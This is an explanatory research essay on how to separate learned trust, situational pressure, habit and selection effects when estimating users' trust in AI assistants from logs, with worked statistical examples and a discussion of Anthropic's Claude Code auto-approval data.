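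A single measurement right after an error would miss any later recovery in trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) measured trust repeatedly before and after a robot did something that damaged it, with 19 people in each of two groups. Trust fell in both groups and then began to recover. By the last measurement, people who had received an explanation from the robot averaged 7.89, close to their earlier level, while the others averaged 6.21 (p = .026). The explanation gave people new information about the robot, so the faster recovery may be a change in learned trust.

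In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller followed 87 people through successive forecasts after an otherwise good advisor gave them bad advice. The results did not confirm algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms even when they outperform people. Given this result and the mixed findings on early and late errors, it is risky to assume that one bad output will have a lasting effect.

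### After a break

A user who takes a break from the tool sees no new outputs, so her learned trust should stay roughly the same, apart from what she forgets. Any tiredness, alarm or deadline pressure should have passed by the time she returns. Suppose the analyst finds an error on the last day before her office closes for two weeks. When she returns, the researcher compares her checking of ordinary chart scripts with that of matched colleagues who had the same holiday but found no error. If she still checks more than they do, lower learned trust is the better explanation.

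The break should be one that users did not choose. People who choose to stop using an assistant for two weeks may have stopped because of the error, and the most disappointed may never return. An office closure avoids this problem and gives both groups the same backlog of work afterwards. The researcher also has to confirm that nobody updated the assistant during the break.

A break is less useful for separating learned trust from habit. Someone who always runs chart scripts without reading them will probably do so again when she returns to the same desk with the same kind of request. Direct evidence is also scarce, because single-session experiments can't include a break.

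### On other tasks and new versions

Learned trust should partly carry over to other tasks, as it did in the three-task experiment, and more strongly when the tasks could fail for the same reason. If the analyst's chart was missing a week of data because the assistant had misread the dates, she would have good reason to check billing scripts that depend on dates, but less reason to check one that only changes an invoice's layout. If she checks both kinds more, she may have become generally wary of the assistant, or she may be having a stressful week. Comparing her with equally busy colleagues would help separate these explanations.

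After a model update, a user who relies on evidence should become less certain and probably check more at first, while a user acting from habit should carry on as before. The difference between users who saw an error in the old version and those who didn't should also shrink, because the old record is now weaker evidence about the system. Researchers need to know what the update changed. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, for example, a software change affects a partner's work in only one area.

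Zhu and colleagues observed something similar in how people phrase requests. They found 246 users who had more than three sessions with the language model GPT-3.5 and then more than three with its successor, GPT-4. These users' last few requests to GPT-3.5 were phrased almost identically, but their first requests to GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a new user's early requests differ from each other. A new version therefore seems to disrupt habits. However, these users chose to try GPT-4, perhaps because they wanted to experiment, and the study did not measure whether they checked the answers.

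| Measure | If learned trust drives checking | If the situation drives it | If it is habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a discovered error | Rises compared with matched users | Rises only if the error changed the circumstances | Little or no change |
| Duration | Fades as the user sees more good outputs | Ends with the circumstances | Any change is brief |
| After a break | The difference remains | The difference is gone | The old routine resumes |
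| On another task | Carries over most where the cause of failure is shared | Depends on the new task's circumstances | Depends on whether the task feels familiar |
| With a new version | Old experience counts for less | No change if the circumstances are the same | The old routine continues unless the update disrupts it |

These are tendencies, and a person's checking can have all three causes at once, so a result on one row is weak evidence. A consistent pattern across several rows would be much stronger evidence.

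### Lasting differences between people

Many studies skip these comparisons and plot behaviour against tenure. That curve can rise or fall even if no user's behaviour changes, so finding that users with more sessions check less does not show that experience taught them to trust the system.

Economists have long faced the same problem when studying repeated choices. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) considers why people who have experienced something, such as unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. In true state dependence, the experience changes the person's later behaviour or circumstances, so an otherwise identical person without it would have acted differently. In spurious state dependence, people differ in lasting, unmeasured ways, and their past experience only reflects those differences.

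Heckman explains this with urns of red and black balls. Suppose drawing a red ball means letting an AI agent work without approval in one session. If each person's urn has a different, fixed mix, people who drew red often will probably do so again, although no draw has changed their urn. This is like a lasting difference in disposition. If everyone starts with the same mix and each red draw adds more red balls to that person's urn, experience itself changes behaviour, as with learned trust.

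In another version, someone replaces part of each urn's contents at random after every draw, regardless of the colour drawn. Recent draws then help to predict the next one, but older draws gradually become less useful. A busy month might have this effect on an analyst, since she would behave similarly from day to day without having learned anything about her assistant.

The remedy for fixed differences is to give each person their own baseline in the analysis:

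behaviour of person i at time t = baseline of person i + b × experience so far + chance

Here b is the effect of experience. If the analysis instead gives everyone the same baseline, b also includes the differences between people and is too high. Heckman applied a more general model to married women's employment. He found that past work still made current work more likely among women past their childbearing years, but that methods that handled the differences between women badly "dramatically overstate" this effect.

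Personal baselines remove only differences that stay constant. Heckman found that the unmeasured differences between women faded over time, so a fixed baseline would not have captured them properly. Conversely, an analysis that ignores real effects of experience will exaggerate how much people differ, as Keane (1997) points out in *Modeling Heterogeneity and State Dependence in Consumer Choice Behavior*.

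People may also have changed before their records begin. In simulations and shopping data, *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* found that common simple ways of handling this could distort the estimated effect of past choices by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

A personal baseline also can't help when the experience never varies within a person. Zhu and colleagues report that users who wrote "please" in their first five sessions did so in 29 percent of later sessions, compared with 2.5 percent for other users. They still found a strong effect of the early sessions after allowing for each user's own tendencies. But whether someone wrote "please" early on has only one value per person, and they modeled it as unrelated to the person's baseline. A naturally polite user would write "please" both early and late, and much of that would appear in their results as an effect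 of the early sessions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes.

### Following the same people

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) shows how much following individual users can change the result. Hicke and Tomlinson tracked 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024, excluding anyone who had used it in the previous three months so that most records would start near a user's first use. The user base as a whole moved towards more complex messages and tasks, but the changes within individuals were only about a third as large. Newcomers with different habits caused most of the overall trend.

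Differences between light and heavy users were even larger, about ten times the changes within individuals. People who would become heavy users already behaved differently in their early sessions. The study measured what people asked for and how they wrote, not whether they trusted the answers, and its averages could hide individuals who changed in opposite directions. Still, the findings are a strong reason to doubt that differences between new and experienced AI users mainly reflect learning.

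Another check is to compare groups who signed up at different times. If users who joined in October and in January behave alike at their hundredth session, tenure is a more plausible explanation than the kind of person who joined. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compared such groups on a platform where people practise a skill. Newer users practised in a way that the study associates with AI prompting, but the 1,712 users who were active both before and after ChatGPT's release did not move towards that pattern. The difference therefore came mainly from who joined.

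Researchers should also keep data from users who later left. Even short records are useful, because researchers can compare these users' first twenty sessions with the first twenty of users who stayed. If the groups already differed in those sessions, some of the apparent effect of tenure comes from which users stayed.

Randomising people's early experience gives the clearest answer. The analyst's company could have all new employees practise on the same two sets of scripts, one with several errors and one with none, in random order. After the first set, everyone would receive identical chart scripts, and the difference in checking between the two groups would measure the effect of that first set. If the scripts are practice material and the trainer explains the errors afterwards, no customer receives a wrong bill and no employee leaves with a false impression. Planting errors in real work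 would be much harder to justify.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, meaning they let the agent run without approving any of its actions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops or the user steps in.

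Anthropic says the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". This is plausible, since someone who has seen hundreds of successful sessions has good reason to expect another. Anthropic also offers a second explanation, that users change how they supervise, from approving each step to interrupting when something goes wrong.

A survey of developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) fits the second explanation. 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, which 65 percent gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. But the survey does not show whether these developers supervised differently when they were new.

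Greater use of full auto-approval could explain the whole rise in interruptions only if users interrupt much more often in those sessions than in others. If both kinds of session have equally many turns, users would have to interrupt 21 percent of turns with full auto-approval and 1 percent without it. The overall rate would then be 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 percent for new users, who use full auto-approval in 20 percent of sessions, and 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9 percent for experienced users, who use it in 40 percent. If the gap between the two rates is smaller than 20 points, something else must also have raised interruptions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks.

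Familiarity with the settings is another possible cause. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, so they had to find and turn on the auto-approval setting. If people find it at different times and leave it on, average use will rise smoothly even though each person changed only once, and perhaps for convenience.

Selection may matter even more. The tenure figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. Such people are unusual and may have used auto-approval heavily from the start.

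For example, suppose that 80 percent of new users are light users who auto-approve 15 percent of their sessions, 20 percent are heavy users who auto-approve 40 percent, and no user's rate ever changes. The average among new users is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 20 percent. Only heavy users reach 750 sessions within five months, so the average among users with that much experience is 40 percent. This matches the reported rise almost exactly, though no user has learned anything and no light user has left in disappointment.

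Experienced users' sessions also took place later, when the agent and the work had changed. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In another Anthropic report, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. Comparing new and experienced users in the same week and on the same kind of task would remove much of this problem.

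The study therefore shows that people with many sessions supervise the agent differently from people with few, but not that individuals came to trust it more. Some probably did, but the Copilot results suggest that a large part of the difference existed from the start. More data from the same logs could resolve much of this uncertainty.

| Further data | Result if trust grew | Result that favours a rival |
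|---|---|---|
| First 50 sessions of users who later reached 750 | Auto-approval near 20 percent | Auto-approval already near 40 percent (selection) |
| When each user first turned on auto-approval | After a run of successful sessions | Soon after learning about the setting, whatever the results (familiarity) |
| Sessions just after a serious error | More manual approval for a while | No change (habit or convenience) |
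| Interruptions within auto-approved sessions only | Fewer with experience, on similar tasks | The same at every level of experience (change of method) |

The first of these would be the easiest, because it only requires regrouping sessions that Anthropic can already link. Any repeat of the study should also treat August 2026 as a break in the data, because Anthropic changed the default way of approving actions that month.

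### Better prompts and faster checks

Experience changes the user's skills as well as their trust. Someone who learns to write better requests gets better outputs and can reasonably check them less. Suppose the assistant gets 70 percent of the analyst's billing scripts right at first, and 80 percent once she learns to state the rounding rules in her requests. Her expectations rise with the results. This learned trust depends partly on her own skill, so it should not extend to a script that a newcomer requested. Giving her some of the newcomer's scripts to review would show whether she makes that distinction.

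It is unclear how much people's requests improve. In Anthropic's Economic Index, the schooling needed to understand a user's request was almost one year higher for each additional year since sign-up, but this compares different people. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individuals' messages became only 6 to 10 percent more complex, and that the share of completed tasks rose by at most 2 percent. Their measure of completion was crude, and two human annotators often disagreed about completion. Growing knowledge of the subject may matter more than phrasing. In Anthropic's report on coding sessions, 15 percent of sessions in which the user seemed a novice at the task ended in verified success, compared with 28 to 33 percent at intermediate level or above.

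A researcher can remove the effect of better requests by giving everyone the same outputs to accept or check. With ordinary logs, the researcher can instead audit a sample of each user's outputs and compare periods when the assistant was equally accurate for that user.

Faster checking can have the opposite effect and hide growing trust. Suppose a new colleague needs 5 minutes to check a chart script, and an error would lose him 20 minutes. Under the rule for checking, he should run a script unread only if he thinks it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. He thinks it is 70 percent likely, so he checks. A year later he can check a script in 2 minutes, which raises the threshold to 90 percent. His estimate has risen to 85 percent, so he still checks every script. His checking rate in the log is the same in both years, although his belief in the assistant has risen by 15 percentage points.

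A researcher who measured minutes of review instead would find a drop from 5 to 2 and might mistake it for a rise in trust. Asking users to review a standard set of scripts every few months would help with both problems. Before each check, the researcher could ask how likely the user thinks the script is to be right, then time the check and record which errors the user finds.

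## Estimating both kinds of trust from one log

In an invented example, a new colleague of the analyst uses the coding assistant for low-stakes charts and high-stakes bills. He receives 100 scripts in both week 1 and week 8, over the same number of sessions.

| | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Charts as a share of his scripts | 80% | 20% |
| Bills as a share of his scripts | 20% | 80% |
| Charts he runs unread | 50% | 70% |
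| Bills he runs unread | 20% | 37% |
| All scripts he runs unread | 44% | 44% |

The session count and the overall rate of running scripts unread barely moved because two changes cancelled out, so a manager who saw only those figures would miss both. The user had become readier to run both kinds of script unread, but his work had shifted towards billing scripts, which he checks more often. If only his behaviour had changed, the overall rate would have risen to 63 percent (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 37). If only his work had changed, it would have fallen to 26 percent. The risk grew even though the overall rate held steady, because the number of billing scripts he ran unread rose from 4 a week to about 30.

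To separate the two effects, we can convert each rate r into log-odds, ln(r ÷ (1 − r)). A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, and lower rates become negative. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so we can add the same effect to any starting rate without the result falling below 0 or rising above 100 percent.

| Log-odds of running a script unread | Week 1 | Week 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.00 | 0.85 | +0.85 |
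| Bills | −1.39 | −0.53 | +0.85 |
| Bills minus charts | −1.39 | −1.38 | |

Higher stakes lower the log-odds by about 1.4 in both weeks, which divides the odds by about four. Seven more weeks of experience raise the log-odds by about 0.85 for both kinds of script, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3.

With 100 scripts a week, each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8, so the effect of experience on this one person could be anywhere from nearly zero to 1.6. The figure of 0.85 also includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two weeks, such as a model update or faster checking.

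### A regression with several causes

A regression estimates the contributions of several causes at once. For each output, it could have this form:

log-odds of unchecked acceptance = personal baseline + b × situation + c × successes seen + d × errors seen + h × previous action + v × model version

The situation is coded 1 for high stakes and 0 for low, the previous action is 1 if the user accepted the last output unchecked, and the model version is 1 after an update. Suppose the estimates are −0.5 for the colleague's baseline, b = −1.4, c = 0.02, d = −0.3, h = 0.6 and v = −0.2. He has seen 40 successes and one error, he ran the last script unread, and there has been no update. If the next script is for a bill (high stakes), the log-odds are −0.5 − 1.4 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.6 = −0.8, which gives a 31 percent chance that he runs it unread. If it is for a chart (low stakes), the log-odds are 0.6,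 or 65 percent.

The personal baseline covers whatever stays constant for one person, including dispositional trust, initial learned trust, skill and the rules of the job. We can attribute differences between baselines to dispositional trust only among people who do the same work and started with the same information about the tool.

A baseline also accounts for the similarity between one person's answers. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* analysed 1,104 trust ratings from 138 people, who each judged eight scenarios. Treating the ratings as independent would have made the results look too certain. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a 14-day study of a companion agent, gave each person a separate baseline for each day. In the analyst's log, a daily baseline would account for the unrecorded effects of a bad night's sleep or an all-day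 deadline.

The situation term, b, measures situational reliance. It measures situational trust only if the user's attitude also changes and the assistant is equally accurate in both situations.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) fitted models of this kind to logs from 17 US Army aviators. Each aviator completed four five-minute trials, doing four tasks at once, and could hand any task to automation. They chose to hand over resource management at least once in 59 of the 68 trials, but communications in only 25. They were more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when their workload was higher. Neither their general trust in automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted their use of automation.

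These results suggest that the situation can matter more than trust, but 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of trust. Use also did not differ between automation that was 70 percent reliable and 90 percent reliable. Five minutes may have been too short for the aviators to notice the difference.

The terms for successes and errors represent learned trust, provided that they count only results the user noticed before acting. Simple counts give the two-hundredth success as much weight as the first. A more realistic model replaces the counts with the belief calculated from them using the Beta-Bernoulli rule, which gives each new result less weight.

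In the three-task experiment, Biswas and colleagues could use people's stated beliefs instead. A 10-point increase in belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating the next question by about 21 percent, while a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14 percent. Ordinary logs don't record self-confidence, so its effect ends up in the model's other terms, mainly those for the baseline and the situation.

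The number of errors a person sees also depends partly on how much he checks. If a new manager tells the colleague to read everything, he will find more errors, and the regression may then make those errors look like the cause of his extra checking. Recording the new rule helps to avoid this.

The previous-action term, h, represents habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, and a checking routine could fade in a similar way. But someone may also leave several scripts in a row unread because they are busy that afternoon, so h measures habit only if the log describes the situation well.

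A small experiment in which the tool makes the colleague check a random tenth of his scripts could help separate learned trust from habit. If a forced check finds nothing wrong, a habit of checking would make him more likely to check the next script, but learned trust would give him no reason to. He might also check more because the forced check reminded him to, so the researcher should see whether the effect lasts beyond the next few scripts.

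Researchers also have to decide whether to assume that people form one habit for the whole tool or a separate habit for each kind of task. In the invented example, a general habit can't explain the rise in unread chart scripts, since the colleague ran 44 percent of all scripts unread in both weeks. A separate habit for charts could have made that rise larger.

The version term, v, measures the change in behaviour after an update. It reflects learned trust if users have heard that the new version is better, but it could also reflect a new button or a faster response. When everyone receives the update on the same day, v also includes the effects of anything else that happened that week. A gradual rollout solves this, because the researcher can compare users who have the update with those still waiting. The model should also give less weight to successes and errors from the old version.

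### When experience teaches users where to trust

The regression so far estimates a single effect of experience on unchecked acceptance for both charts and bills. But the colleague may learn that the assistant is good at charts and poor at bills. Adding an interaction term, situation × experience, allows the effect of experience to differ between charts and bills.

Suppose by week 8 he ran 85 percent of charts unread but still only 20 percent of bills. The log-odds would have risen by 1.73 for charts and not at all for bills, giving an interaction of −1.73. A model without this term would give an average effect that was wrong for both tasks. The interaction represents task-specific learned trust, again provided nothing else about the two tasks changed.

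Users may also learn to recognise good outputs within one kind of task. If 90 percent of charts are right, the colleague could reach his 70 percent unchecked rate by running 70 percent of both right and wrong charts unread. He could also reach it by running about 74 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones unread, which would mean he has learned which charts to trust. To detect this second pattern, the researcher needs to know which outputs were right and add an interaction between correctness and experience to the model.

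An interaction can appear on one scale but not another. In the original example, experience raised the unchecked rate by 20 percentage points for charts and 17 for bills, although the change in log-odds was the same for both. Researchers should therefore report the rates as well as the log-odds, and avoid drawing conclusions from a small interaction that appears on only one scale.

### Trust as a hidden quantity

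The regression predicts actions from past events without including trust itself. Hidden-state models add trust as a quantity that nobody observes directly and that carries over from one output to the next:

trust now = trust before + learning from the last result + chance

log-odds of unchecked acceptance = personal baseline + g × trust now + b × situation

The weight g determines how strongly trust affects behaviour. The situation term returns to normal as soon as a deadline passes, whereas hidden trust stays lower after an error until new results raise it, so the order of events helps separate the two causes. These models can include occasional trust ratings without requiring one for every output, and they also quantify the uncertainty in each trust estimate.

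*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) traces these models to work by Lee and Moray on a simulated orange-juice plant. Operators rated their trust after each of 60 trials over three days. In the model, current trust depends on trust in the previous trial, on the plant's performance and faults in the current and previous trials, and on chance. Because the operators reported their trust, the model did not yet have to treat it as a hidden variable.

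Bayesian models give this memory a specific form. Guo and Yang's model extends the Beta-Bernoulli rule by giving successes and failures different weights. For a user with a belief of 0.90 and a strength of 10, one failure lowers the belief to 0.82 if the weights are equal, or to 0.69 if a failure counts three times as much as a success. The review reports that this model predicted trust better than two earlier ones, but the model treats the automation's ability as constant.

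Another model in the review, Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo, estimates how much a person trusts a robot that they supervise and sometimes take over from. It infers this trust from the robot's performance, the person's interventions and their occasional reports of trust. OPTIMo predicted people's behaviour accurately in a simulation, but according to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, neither the model nor the experiment accounted for risk.

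Leaving out risk can badly distort estimates of trust. In a hidden Markov model, trust switches between a few separate hidden states, such as high and low. Suppose the analyst runs 80 percent of charts unread when her trust is high and 20 percent when it is low, and both states are equally likely. If she checks a chart, the probability of high trust falls from 50 to 20 percent. With a stakes effect of −1.4, she would run 50 percent of bills unread in the high state and 6 percent in the low one, so checking a bill lowers the probability only to 35 percent. If the model omits stakes, a checked bill lowers the estimate as much as a checked chart does, and a week of billing work could look like a collapse in trust.

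*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted one hidden Markov model to the combined actions of 16 people and estimated a 94 percent chance that a person started with low trust. The paper suggests that failures during practice may explain this. But if some people are always cautious and others always relaxed, one model for everyone may describe them as the same kind of person in different states of trust. The researchers also named the states themselves, since the data contain only actions.

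Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues propose separating the layers of trust by how fast they change, with situational trust changing over seconds or minutes, learned trust over hours or days, and dispositional trust over years. This is a useful rule of thumb for deciding how fast each part of a model may change, but it doesn't define the layers. One bad bill can lower learned trust within a minute, and a month-end rush can affect situational trust for a week.

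### Why different models can fit the same log

Under the rule for checking, users skip a check when p, their estimate of the chance that the output is right, exceeds a threshold set by the time and effort of checking and the loss from an error. If actions depend only on the gap between p and the threshold, raising p by 10 points has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 10 points. A model in which learned trust rose can therefore fit the actions as well as one in which checking became slower or the loss from an error became smaller.

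Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a more general result for simulated users who choose repeatedly between options and learn from the outcomes. Suppose an assistant is right 60 percent of the time, but its user notices only half of its errors. This user sees an apparent success 80 percent of the time, as does someone who notices every error of an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time. If the two users start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, no record of their actions, however long, can distinguish them.

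The proof assumes that the observer sees only actions, so an audit showing that the assistant was right 60 percent of the time would settle this example. Biechy and colleagues also show that deliberate failures can expose one kind of bias, in which people discount bad results that contradict their expectations. After enough failures, an unbiased user stops choosing the option, while a biased user keeps choosing it. The test can fail for users who misperceive results whatever they expect. Researchers studying a coding assistant could run this test with practice scripts.

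Even models that differ in principle can be hard to tell apart from short records. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas and colleagues simulated ten-round sequences of belief ratings from seven models and then tried to identify which model had produced each sequence. They succeeded 60 percent of the time for a model in which the rating never changes, but only 4 to 16 percent of the time for four of the others. Researchers should run the same test before interpreting a real log. If they can't identify the correct model from simulated data, a model's good fit to the real data is only weak evidence for that model.

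### What each explanation predicts

Some measures are much better than others at distinguishing the explanations. In the table, "requirement" means either a target for using the tool or a rule for checking its work.

| Measure | Learned trust | Situational trust | Habit | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per week | Steady or rising | Change with the circumstances | Steady | Close to the target |
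| Unchecked acceptance of charts and bills | Differs if their track records differ | Can differ even with equal track records | Each stays at its usual rate | Near zero where a rule requires checks |
| Errors the user has seen | Lower unchecked acceptance | No effect in unchanged circumstances | Little effect | No effect |
| A forced check that finds no error | Next check no more likely | No effect in unchanged circumstances | Next check more likely | No effect |
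| Stated chance that the output is right | Follows the track record | Can change without new experience | Barely predicts checking | Barely predicts checking |
| End of a target or rule | No effect | No effect | Old behaviour continues for a while | Behaviour changes at once |

Sessions per week are the least useful measure here because they can be steady under every explanation. What the user does after a rule ends is much more informative, although they could keep up the old behaviour out of either habit or trust. Their reaction to an error would then help separate the two.

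### Checking the estimates against direct questions

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* reviews existing measures and sorts them into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. A log contains behaviour, so the most practical way to test a trust estimate based on it is to ask users directly how much they trust the AI.

People's trust ratings predict some of their behaviour. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people each solved 30 problems with an AI's advice. After each one, they saw the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When they disagreed with the AI on the next problem, those with higher trust were more likely to switch to its answer. Across the trust levels, the correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task and the AI. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their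 trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower.

But Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably identify moments of high or low trust from the interactions alone. Both results can hold because the strong correlations are between averages. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30 percent at a trust of 0 to 70 percent at a trust of 10. The averages then correlate perfectly with trust. Yet if a user's trust is equally likely to be 2 or 8, observing one switch raises the probability that their trust is 8 from 50 to only 62 percent.

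Other studies find weaker links. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's ratings of their reliance on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings explained 18 percent of the variation. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed earlier research and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. They also found that more reliable automation raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. In the colour experiment by Holland and colleagues, by contrast, use changed with reliability but trust ratings did not.

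Because people use rating scales differently, a better test compares changes within each person. Before a random tenth of decisions, the tool could ask the user how likely the script is to be right, and the researcher could fit the model without some users' answers. The model passes if it predicts changes in those answers better than assuming that each person always gives their usual answer.

The same answers help interpret the situation term. Suppose b is −1.4, and the researcher adds the stated probability to the regression. If b only moves to −1.3, people check bills more often for reasons other than their estimate of accuracy, such as the larger loss. If b moves to −0.5, much of the effect probably comes from lower estimates of accuracy for bills. Those lower estimates would be evidence of situational trust if the assistant is equally accurate on both and users have learned nothing new.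 Small changes in b mean little, because adding a predictor can alter the other log-odds estimates even when it explains none of their effect.

### What the log must contain

| Information | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A code for each user and the time of each event | Personal baseline and previous action |
| Task, stakes and deadline before the user acts | Situation |
| The output, the user's action and any check | Unchecked acceptance |
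| What the user found out about the result, and when | Successes and errors seen |
| Correctness of a random sample of outputs | Comparing situations at equal accuracy |
| Model version and interface | Effects of updates |
| Rules, targets and default settings | Requirements |
| Occasional answers to direct questions | Validation |

In *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system for studying trust in chatbots, each record combines the chatbot's latest behaviour with the participant's ratings from the previous step, so the reaction to an error appears one record later. A researcher who compared values within a single record would match each error with trust ratings given before it, and might conclude that errors have no effect.

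The log should also record whether the user had a real decision to make. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The regression should count the choice to allow this as one decision and leave out the actions that follow. In 31 of the 290 reports, including some of those 80, prompts showed a command without its effect on the files, so opening such a prompt hardly counts as checking the action.

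It also matters whether people turn the automation on without being prompted. Ranes's team recorded prompted and unprompted activations separately and found that unprompted activation was more strongly related to how long aviators kept the automation on.

### The privacy cost

Estimating learned trust requires linking one person's sessions over weeks or months. The linked record also shows how carefully each employee works, when they get tired and which errors they let through. An employer could use it to judge or discipline people. Employees who expect this may open files without reading them to look careful, much as staff at the medical-device company typed pointless queries to meet a quota. Protecting employees' privacy therefore also helps keep the data reliable.

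Researchers can replace names with codes, keep the key separate and store a label such as "billing script, high stakes" instead of the full request. They can report results only for groups and delete the links when the study ends. But codes offer little protection in a small team. If only the analyst writes billing scripts, everyone will know whose records carry that label.

Even if a user's code changes every session, a researcher can compare charts with bills within a session and see how the user reacts in the minutes after an error. The researcher needs a lasting code to measure how that reaction fades over several weeks or whether it persists after a holiday. An employer could limit lasting codes to volunteers for a fixed period, although people who volunteer to have their checking watched may be more careful than their colleagues.
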